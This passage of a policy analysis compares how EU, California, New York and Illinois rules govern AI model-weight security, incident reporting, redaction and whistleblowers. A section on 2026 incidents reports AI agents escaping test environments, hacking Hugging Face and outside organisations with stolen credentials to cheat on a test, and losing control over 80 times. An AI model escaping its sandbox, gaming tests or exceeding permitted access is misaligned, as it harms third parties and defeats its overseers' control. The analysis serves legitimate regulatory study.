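| Assurance | Outside security reviews; frequent red teaming; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; integrity tests of staff; constant monitoring | Whether its own experts are good enough to make outside reviews unnecessary |

The register must list any copy of the weights held by a cloud company, because it covers all locations, not only the developer's own buildings. The state laws leave open whether such copies are covered.

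Appendix 4 omits two of the measures RAND adds at SL3: approval by more than one person and two independent layers of defence. An engineer with a less protected interface could therefore export the weights without anyone else's approval, and the alert that Appendix 4 lists would sound only if the copy went to an unmanaged device. Appendix 4 also calls for red teaming but doesn't require the elite outside team that RAND recommends at SL3. It includes none of the SL4 additions in RAND's table, such as hardware limits on data leaving storage and the vetting of investors.

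A company's measures must meet the Security Goal, which always covers insider threats, so following the list in Appendix 4 is not enough by itself. If one dishonest engineer could steal the weights, the company would need another safeguard, such as a second person's approval, even though Appendix 4 does not require it by name.

Companies may also replace the measures listed in Appendix 4, because the Code requires them to meet each measure's objective but not to use the listed means. For example, the listed means of protecting stored weights includes keeping the encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip. A company with different equipment could keep them on a separate key-storage device if that protects the weights equally well. This flexibility is reasonable because data centres differ, but an outsider cannot assume that a signatory uses every listed measure.

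The company may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, for example by starting a long training run with lighter protection and adding more at set points. If the model's abilities jumped between two of those points, a thief could steal a nearly finished model while it still had the lighter protection.

### What the drafters changed in the last round

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025), the last version before the final text, committed signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5. Outsiders could have looked up what SL3 means. The final text, published four months later, does not require any level on RAND's scale.

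| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required level | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent, with higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 | The company's own Security Goal, with a minimum set of attackers |
| Attackers | Well-resourced non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders | Non-state groups of a defined size, insiders and "other expected" attackers |
| What it protects | Unreleased weights, and "associated assets" such as research insights, training data and training code | The model and its physical infrastructure |
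| Standard of protection | "State-of-the-art" | "Adequate" and "appropriate" |
| Role of RAND's report | Sets the minimum | One example of guidance to compare with |

The final text hardly changed the minimum attacker that signatories must defend against, but it dropped the list of measures that came with the RAND level, which is a larger loss. Under the draft, a journalist could have asked a signatory whether two people had to approve access to the weights, and a "no" would have needed an explanation. The draft also referred to SL4 and SL5, the levels meant for state-backed attackers, while the final text uses the word "expected", whose meaning is open to dispute.

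There are some good reasons for the change. RAND did not intend its lists as a certification standard, and a European rule tied to one American report would have become outdated if RAND had revised it. But the drafters could have kept a required level and let the AI Office update its definition. Companies and civil society groups both had a chance to argue their case, since the drafters received 336 responses to their survey on the second draft and asked for more on the third. The final chapter does not explain the change.

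The final text also omits research secrets. The draft covered algorithmic insights and training code, which neither California nor New York protects. The term "associated assets" remains only in the glossary's definition of theft of model weights, which applies to incident reports, and the text does not explain what those assets are. A company might therefore have to report the theft of its training code even though Commitment 6 does not expressly require the company to protect it.

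### What goes to the AI Office and what goes to the public

Signatories write two documents about their security. One, the Safety and Security Framework, describes in general terms how the company manages systemic risk and outlines the protections it would need at each level of model capability. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it internally. Every update comes with a log of what changed and why.

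A company must describe its Security Goal in the second document, the Model Report, which it prepares for each model before the model goes on the market. The report must also describe all the security measures in place, how they meet the goal and how far they match international standards or guidance such as RAND's report. If the company replaced a listed measure, it must justify the substitute. It must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Code permits redactions only where national security laws require them.

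This is close to ideal for an official trying to estimate the control gap. RAND's lists are public, so the AI Office can compare the company's measures with them, and the company itself has to discuss how well they match.

A company acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version, which need not include the security section. The AI Office could therefore learn the Security Goal three weeks after customers start using the model. A company that uses a model only for its own research does not have to send a Model Report at all, even though its duty to protect the weights starts during development. The transparency reports required in New York and California do not cover such models either.

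The public gets much less, because signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures, but the Code does not require it to state the Security Goal. A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one that has already passed the full process.

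| Indicator | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and staff | No figures required, though the Commission can ask | Nothing required |
| Attacker defended against | Described in the Model Report | Only if the company chooses to include it |
| Measures in place | All of them, with reasons for substitutes | High-level description, where a summary is necessary |
| Independent test results | Reports from outside reviews, where they exist and confidentiality allows | Nothing required |
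| Breaches and near misses | Reports of serious incidents, a theft of weights within five days | Nothing required |

Another measure in the Code requires a company's directors to oversee the allocation of staff and money to the people who manage systemic risk. The company doesn't have to report that budget to anyone, so the measure adds nothing to the spending row.

### A company that plans only for criminals

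Suppose a developer with one of the world's most capable models writes a Security Goal that covers only the minimum. It prepares for attacks by ten professional hackers with €1 million and by its own employees. Under "other expected threat actors", it writes that it expects none.

The AI Office would learn this from the Model Report when the model went on sale, or at most three weeks later. It could ask why a company with such a model does not expect a foreign intelligence service to target it, and it could treat the answer as a failure to follow Measure 6.1. The outcome would depend largely on whether the Office's staff knew enough about state espionage to reject the company's reasoning.

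Nobody else would necessarily find out, because the company could publish a summary that accurately lists its encryption, access controls and background checks without mentioning the attackers they should stop. Its customers, a California official and a researcher comparing developers would all read the same summary. The AI Office could not simply tell them, because the AI Act obliges it to protect the confidential information it receives. The company would run a legal risk only if it publicly claimed to be safe from state-backed attackers, since California's ban on misleading statements would probably cover that claim.

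An honest company might still state the limit in its public summary, as Anthropic did in its own policy in 2025, but it would get no credit under the Code for doing so.

Suppose the company had planned at launch to defend against intelligence services, then lowered its security goal a year later while still selling the same model. The Code's rules for updating a Model Report have the same weakness as OpenAI's. Unless the model changes or a serious incident occurs, the company largely decides whether weaker protection calls for an update.

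### The Commission's first requests

The Commission used its enforcement powers within a month of gaining them in August 2026. In an interview published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had demanded information from some developers of the "most advanced" models. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, and Virkkunen said the main question was how they prevent humans or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked about outside evaluators' access to models, how the companies respond to outside security recommendations, and monitoring after release.

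A second set of requests went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Press accounts later confused the two sets. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described the Commission as reviewing safety and security replies from more than 30 companies, but both Euractiv and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* tie that number to copyright. The number of companies that had to answer questions about weight security is therefore unknown, and probably much smaller than 30.

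Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. On 1 September a Commission spokesman confirmed only "close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October Virkkunen said both had received binding requests, as had several unspecified Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)). Including Chinese companies is useful because none of the well-known ones has signed the Code, so without the requests the Commission would have no Security Goal from them to read.

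These requests can go beyond the Model Report. Mondaq explains that under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand any additional information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. That could include security budgets and headcounts, if the Commission could show why it needed them to judge whether protection was adequate. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. A company that ignores a request faces a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for inadequate security is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation in New York.

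By mid-October 2026 the Commission had published no findings or fines, and none of the answers. A request for information is an early step and does not imply that a company broke the law. Outsiders might learn little about how well a company protects its weights even from a finding against it, because the Commission could describe the violation without describing the defences.

The incidents behind the requests have also raised a legal question that affects weight security, which is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. In July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating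 both companies and that the answer to the legal question was uncertain. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Recital 115 of the Act supports her on cybersecurity, because it extends protection to the entire life cycle where appropriate, but a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no duty by itself.

If a court held that the Act does not apply to a model before it goes on the market, Article 55 might not require developers to protect their newest weights, the ones a foreign government would most want to copy. Signatories would still have promised to protect them under Commitment 6, but the code is voluntary and they can leave it at any time.

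## Which thefts and break-ins must be reported

Breaches and near misses are the only indicator of a lab's security that comes from real attackers, so a duty to report every theft of model weights would give officials evidence that no published framework contains. Neither California nor New York imposes this duty. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it injures or kills somebody.

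### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, and the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, define the term in the same words. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
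- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Several summaries of SB 53 state the injury condition loosely. A National Law Review article words the definition so that the condition might apply only to loss of control and not to access to weights. The law firm ZwillGen's summary includes behaviour that "materially risks" death, although only the deception clause covers danger that has not yet caused harm. A forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, lists unauthorised transfer of weights with no condition. Readers of these summaries could easily conclude that developers must report every stolen model to California.

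The condition "results in death or bodily injury" most naturally applies to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because it follows their shared object, the model weights. A lawyer could still argue for the broader reading by saying that the condition qualifies only exfiltration, the last item in the series.

The bill's history also supports the narrow reading. In July 2025 the definition covered any unauthorised access to weights and did not mention injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers added the injury condition on 5 September, a week before the bill passed, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported. A second analysis by the committee, from 11 September, lists the change among those made to address opponents' concerns and describes it as limiting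 some categories to events that "actually result in harm". Senator Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say who had made the individual edits.

Lawmakers had a reasonable case for some limit. Under the July wording, an engineer who opened a folder of weights with a colleague's login would have caused a reportable incident, and a hundred such reports could make an important one easy to miss. But lawmakers could have solved that problem by covering only the copying of complete weights. Injury is a poor test of a theft's importance, because the harm usually comes later, once the thief has trained away the model's safeguards.

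### How fast a developer must report

| Instrument | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers it |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers the danger |
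| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

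California's reporting deadline gives a developer that investigates slowly more time than New York's does. A developer that found suspicious traffic in May and confirmed a reportable incident in July could argue in California that it "discovered" the incident in July. In New York, the 72 hours would probably have started in May or June, when the evidence first supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

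The 24-hour duty requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, but only about a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would not cover a stolen model that someone was about to use in a deadly attack, because a theft of weights counts only once it has injured somebody. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and officials would have good reason to read the clause more broadly.

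A report to either state contains little that would help an official estimate the security gap. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It does not cover how an intruder got in, how long the intruder stayed or which barriers failed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

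### Five days under the Code

The EU Code's Commitment 9 is much closer to what an official would need. It defines exfiltration as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing the weights or "associated assets", or transferring them out of secure storage. An intruder who opened the weights without taking them would count, and a well-founded suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report.

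A signatory's first report must cover the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The final version includes a root-cause analysis, with any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related pattern of near misses that the company found while monitoring a model on the market. The AI Office could use the start and end dates to work out how long an intruder went unnoticed.

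The five-day rule appears to cover theft by people, because the definition of exfiltration refers to an "unauthorised actor", which plainly includes a human thief. A company could try to argue otherwise, because the rule applies when the involvement of its model "led to" a breach, and that wording fits a model that hacks its way out better than one that somebody steals.

A company could raise a harder objection, that the quiet copying of its weights is not a serious incident under the AI Act. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing ones. The better view is that signatories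 accepted the Code's list, because otherwise the five-day deadline for theft would have almost no purpose. Meta and other companies that did not sign have a stronger version of the argument, since only the Act binds them.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes a system administrator in October and copies the complete weights of an unreleased model, leaving no obvious trace. The developer discovers the copying in an old log the following March. By then the service is using the model to look for weaknesses in other countries' networks, but nobody has been injured.

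The developer does not have to report to anyone from October to March, because every reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. Its duties in March depend on the legal instrument.

| Instrument | Reportable in March? | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No | None |
| New York's 2026 act | No | None |
| EU Code, for a signatory | Yes | 5 days, AI Office |
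| SB 53 as it stood in July 2025 | Yes | 15 days, California Attorney General |
| First RAISE bill | Probably | 72 hours, New York Attorney General |

The other state clauses would not require the developer to report this theft. The catastrophic-risk clause applies only when the model itself does something dangerous that leads to large-scale harm, and here a person did the stealing. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer, not an administrator who does. The developer could keep the theft secret unless some other duty applied, such as a stock-market rule on breaches at listed companies.

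New York's first bill fell between California's two versions. The New York State Assembly text covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, but only when the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm.

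The developer's own tests would have supplied much of the evidence. A company that had concluded its model could help a novice make a biological weapon could hardly have denied that the model's theft increased the risk. It might still have argued that the thief already had weapons laboratories and gained nothing, much as Anthropic did when it left state programmes out of its ASL-3 standard. But it would have had to decide within 72 hours and would have risked a penalty if it was wrong.

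The same bill also covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. If the bribed administrator had disabled the alarms and then failed to copy the file, the developer might have had to report the attempt. Neither state's current law requires developers to report near misses of this kind. New York's injury condition comes from California's wording, which Hochul's office chose when it replaced the bill.

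An injury can still make the October theft reportable later. If somebody used the copied model in August to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the theft would have resulted in a death. California would then learn of it within 15 days, five months after the developer did. But the developer would first have to connect the attack to its own model, and the copy runs on someone else's chips and sends the developer no data. It might have to learn of the connection from an intelligence agency, which could prefer to keep it secret.

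Neither act sets a minimum severity for "bodily injury", so a burglar who reached the weight servers, copied nothing and broke a guard's arm while leaving would probably cause a reportable incident, while an intelligence service that copied all the weights without injuring anyone would not.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI agents broke out of the developers' tests and into other organisations, rather than outsiders breaking into the developers. These incidents still matter for weight security, because the barriers meant to keep a test agent off the internet resemble those that should stop weights from leaving. An agent that can get past the first kind may be able to get past the second.

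In July, OpenAI discovered that agents running on its internal research models had compromised its own systems and then hacked into Hugging Face, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the platform's servers, where they looked for secret information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test because it believed the environment was isolated (*Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, KTVU, 2026).

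Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The decision is easy to accept under most parts of the definition. The agents' escape was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the deception clause, which requires no injury, covers the attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had worked together on message boards without human involvement. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and such a test is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer.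 However, using an unknown software flaw to leave a test environment subverts a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The state would also have had to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. An autonomous attack on a real company seems to be decent evidence of that, but the act sets no threshold for "materially".

The July 2025 text would probably have required a report. It counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", so the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers might have been enough. Its deception clause also had no catastrophic-risk test.

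No report to Cal OES about the attack is publicly known. OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public finding out, since such reports are exempt from public-records requests. Hugging Face could also have filed one, because the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* accepts reports from members of the public, although the act requires Cal OES to review only those from developers.

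In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those break-ins or similar ones at Meta. It also did not cover a case from May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. That case became public only when Reuters reported it in September. Neither act would cover an agent's intrusion into a government health-insurance portal, because copying records can seriously harm patients without physically injuring them.

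The Code's five-day rule explicitly lists both cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights, so the Hugging Face, Anthropic and German cases all look reportable for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models before they go on the market, which weakens the legal duty for unreleased models, but Commitment 9 covers the entire life cycle. Commitment 9 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

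California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The most useful number for outsiders came from the investigation behind the suit. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. SB 53 required OpenAI to report only those episodes that injured somebody or involved deception serious enough for the fourth clause. Bonta complained that the company had withheld details of dozens of incidents, so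 the state may not know how serious they were.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that stricter rules could also burden rivals with fewer resources. The monitoring requirement would address escapes like the one in July. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal controls, and these might make self-exfiltration harder. The proposal would not require developers to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

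*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Why a low count can mean weak security

Even a law that covered every theft would produce misleading counts. The expected number of reports is

reports = intrusions × detection rate × share covered,

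where the detection rate is the fraction of intrusions that the developer notices, and the share covered is the fraction of those that the law requires it to report.

Two hypothetical companies must by law report every intrusion they notice. The first has good defences and monitoring. Attackers get in twice a year and it notices 90 percent of intrusions, so it files 1.8 reports a year on average. Attackers get into the second company 10 times a year and it notices 10 percent of intrusions, so it files one report a year on average. The second company has five times as many intrusions but files about half as many reports. It also has about a 35 percent chance of noticing no intrusions in a year, and so reporting none, compared with 1 percent for the first.

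An outsider who knew a company's detection rate could estimate the true number of intrusions from the number reported. One reported intrusion suggests about one real intrusion if the company catches 90 percent of them, but about ten if it catches 10 percent. No instrument requires developers to report their detection rates, though outside tests can estimate them. If testers staged 20 intrusions and the security team noticed six, the rate would be about 30 percent, and three reported intrusions would suggest roughly ten real ones. The true number would probably be higher, because state-backed attackers are harder to notice than most testers.

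The injury condition makes the state counts nearly useless for measuring security. If one intrusion in 50 led to an injury that the developer could trace, the better company would file a report about once in 28 years and the worse one about once in 50 years. In a decade, an outsider would most likely see no reports from either.

The events of 2026 suggest that developers' own detection was patchy. Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion into its systems, and a news agency revealed the German case. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. These attacks were conspicuous and came from agents that OpenAI was supposed to be watching, whereas an intelligence service copying a file would try much harder to go unnoticed.

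Reporting duties can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. In both states, a developer risks a penalty if it fails to report an incident it knows about, but a developer with weak monitoring finds fewer incidents to report. Each act requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but neither sets a minimum standard for doing so. The Code requires more. Signatories must check sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and make it easier for users and others to report incidents. These sources might reveal an attack that used stolen weights, but they would rarely reveal the theft itself.

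### The annual summaries

The public will see these reports mainly through annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information. Cal OES must produce its summaries from 1 January 2027 and send them to the Legislature and the Governor. New York's office starts on 1 January 2028. Both must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

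Companies that report incidents will be hard to keep anonymous because there are so few of them. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted only five that met SB 53's thresholds for both computing and revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the group is still small enough that readers could correctly guess the company from a sentence such as "an employee copied the weights of an unreleased model". Cal OES will therefore have a reason to publish little more than totals.

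If California's first summary lists zero thefts, that could mean that there were none, that nobody noticed them or that they injured nobody. Readers could not use the total to tell a developer near SL4 from one near SL2. The act doesn't require Cal OES to explain these possibilities, so a legislator who reads "no incidents involving model weights" might reasonably but wrongly take it as good news.

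New York's office has more freedom because its summary must also include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the act it recommends. For instance, it could publish the share of incidents that developers discovered themselves, which would give a rough idea of the industry's detection rate without identifying anyone. It could also ask developers to report thefts that caused no injury, using its power to consider further reporting requirements, though a developer might argue that this would rewrite the statute's definition. In California, only the Legislature could make that change.

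## Redaction, confidential filings and audits

Cal OES will know more about each reported incident than it publishes in its annual summary, and access to other security documents also depends on the reader. The public can read what companies post on their websites, and state regulators also receive some confidential filings. From 2028, auditors working under Illinois' SB 315 will be able to read documents that neither the public nor the regulators have seen.

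| Document | Public | State regulator | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | With any redactions | With any redactions | In full |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Yes, in confidence | If reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Incident reports | Anonymised totals | Yes | Outside the required audit |
| Audit report | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report | Writes it |
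| Access logs, test results, staffing records | Nothing | Only through an investigation or a whistleblower | If reasonably necessary for the audit |

### What a company may redact

The three state acts share one redaction rule, worded almost identically in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

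The description of a redaction can be informative. If a company writes that it has removed the number of employees who can copy the complete weights, because the number would help someone looking for a person to bribe, readers learn that the company keeps such a count. But a company can avoid revealing this by leaving the number out from the start, since it only has to explain text that it redacts. A vague framework without redactions can therefore look more open than a detailed one with ten.

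The company decides what it needs to redact, and no official reviews the choice before publication. Redacting a network diagram would be easy to defend on cybersecurity grounds. Trade secret claims are harder to defend, because information normally counts as a trade secret only if its secrecy gives the owner a commercial advantage. A security budget might qualify, since rivals could learn from it. An admission that the company could not stop an intelligence service probably would not, because it would embarrass the company without giving its rivals any useful information.

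State regulators, like the public, see only the redacted text. SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework but not to send it to Cal OES, and it gives the office no express power to demand the full version. The Attorney General could seek the full version in an investigation or a lawsuit, which is when the five-year retention rule would matter. The AI Office, by contrast, receives almost complete frameworks from the EU Code's signatories.

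### Quarterly filings on internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The filing is due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. New York's office has to agree to that schedule, while a company in California only has to notify Cal OES in writing.

These filings can cover a model that the company uses only for its own research, which the transparency reports miss. They may also touch on weight security. If a company lets AI agents maintain the servers that hold its weights, a serious assessment would consider whether an agent could copy the weights out, and the summary might describe the barriers. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would not normally appear, because it doesn't result from the company's own use of the model. The duty also applies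 to "any" assessment the company makes, so a company that makes few has little to send.

Cal OES must restrict the filings to staff with a specific need to know. The filings are exempt from California's public-records law, as are incident reports and whistleblower reports. The legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

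New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use filed under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section, so the New York drafters may have copied its structure without checking the numbers. A journalist could argue that these filings are open to public records requests, though a court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention. Illinois made a similar mistake. Its exemption covers whistleblower reports made under section 30 of its act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

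The states also differ on which filings agencies may share. California expressly permits Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the clause does not mention the quarterly summaries. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies. The difference matters when attackers are backed by foreign governments, because federal counterintelligence agencies know far more about them than an emergency services office does.

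### The argument for secrecy

A company that discloses little can argue that it should withhold descriptions of its defences because the details would help attackers.

Published details help attackers, but they help less when an attacker can try more often. In the earlier example of three routes to the weights, bribery worked 15 percent of the time and the other two routes 1 percent each. An attacker who can try only one route succeeds about 6 percent of the time by picking at random, and 15 percent of the time if they know that bribery is the weak point. An attacker who can try all three succeeds about 17 percent of the time, whether or not the company has published anything. On these numbers, secrecy protects mainly against weaker attackers and does little against an intelligence service that can keep trying.

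That comparison assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If each failure had a 50 percent chance of exposing and ending the operation, an attacker who tried the routes in random order would succeed about 10 percent of the time, and one who knew to start with bribery about 16 percent. Secrecy therefore offers some protection even against a state if the company notices failed attempts, but less if its monitoring is poor.

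Cryptographers design a cipher assuming that attackers know how it works and lack only the key. An AI developer cannot follow that rule completely. It can change a key in seconds, but replacing a building, a supplier or a team takes months or years, so it has good reason to keep specific weaknesses in any of these secret.

The claim that published descriptions contain details useful to attackers is much weaker. Attackers learn almost nothing from reading that a company encrypts its weights, limits access and monitors for unusual activity, because they would have assumed all three. Anthropic's 2024 list was far more detailed and even included the use of fake weights as bait, yet the company judged it safe to publish. A company might reply that attackers can combine harmless facts. Job advertisements can reveal which security products it uses, and planning applications can show where its data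 centres are. But those sources are already public, and an intelligence service can collect them without reading a frontier AI framework.

Even where both claims hold, they justify keeping a detail from the public but not necessarily from a regulator or auditor. A separate reason to keep it from a regulator is that a state office with a list of missing protections at each of the largest AI companies would be a valuable target, and might be easier to break into than the companies. Illinois reduces this danger by letting a company make its auditor read sensitive papers on site and by giving the state only a redacted report, but officials then have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

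A stated security level would help an attacker, though less than details of the defenses would. If a developer announced that it had reached SL3, an intelligence service could look up RAND's lists and guess that the company lacked hardware limits on how fast data can leave its storage. The greater danger is that thieves could rank the companies and pick the weakest. Announcing only a minimum, such as "at least SL2", would make the companies harder to rank.

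The result of a test, without its details, reveals even less. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a usable route to the weights exists, and the company announces that an outside team tried for six weeks and failed. If such a team would find an existing route half the time, the attacker should lower his estimate to about 67 percent, which can only discourage him. If the team got in, his estimate rises to nearly 100 percent, but he doesn't know which route it used, and the company can wait to publish until it has closed that route. Either result would be very useful to the public, which has no other information. The secrecy argument therefore supports withholding network plans and unfixed flaws, but it doesn't support withholding everything about levels and test results, which the state acts permit.

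### False statements and broken promises

Because officials do not inspect the companies, the state acts rely heavily on their bans on false statements. The acts bar every frontier developer from misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and they also bar large developers from misleading claims about following their frameworks.

The good-faith exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest. Suppose a company writes that 50 employees can copy its weights, when the true number is 300. If the security chief relied on an access list that nobody had updated for two years, the statement may have been honest, but a court could find it unreasonable. A company can safely say nothing about a security test, but a half-truth about it is risky. If the company announced that "outside experts tested our weight storage" and left out that the experts had stolen a copy, it would probably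 mislead readers, because most would assume that it had passed.

The ban on false claims about catastrophic risk is weaker for companies with less revenue, because all three acts set civil penalties only for large frontier developers. A young, well-funded company like the one in the earlier example could train a model above the computing threshold while earning less than $500 million a year. It would break the law by lying about its weight security, but the acts provide no fine for it. California's Attorney General might be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law instead, which he has already used against OpenAI.

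California can penalize large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. Illinois uses New York's scale, which rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. New York's act states that a developer may argue that another person, possibly a thief, or another factor was responsible for the harm.

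The acts do not define what counts as one violation. If a framework requires two people to approve every export of weights, and one engineer exports them alone 12 times, a California court could count one violation or 12. Even a $12 million fine would be small next to the $342 million that the company in the earlier example saves by spending what is best for itself instead of what the public needs. A finding that the company had lied might hurt it more than the fine, by giving customers and investors a reason to sue or leave.

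### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that filings omit, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a test that went badly. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

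A security engineer who protects the weights should count as a covered employee. For this part of the law, California kept a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight thefts that cause property damage as well as those that injure somebody. But the law does not protect every disclosure by a covered employee. Weak security alone does not violate SB 53, so an engineer who reports it has to show either that the company broke its own framework or that the danger is specific and substantial. It is hard to prove that a company broke a framework that promises only "appropriate" controls. Showing a specific and substantial danger is fairly easy if the engineer knows that a foreign intelligence service has copied a model that can help make biological weapons.

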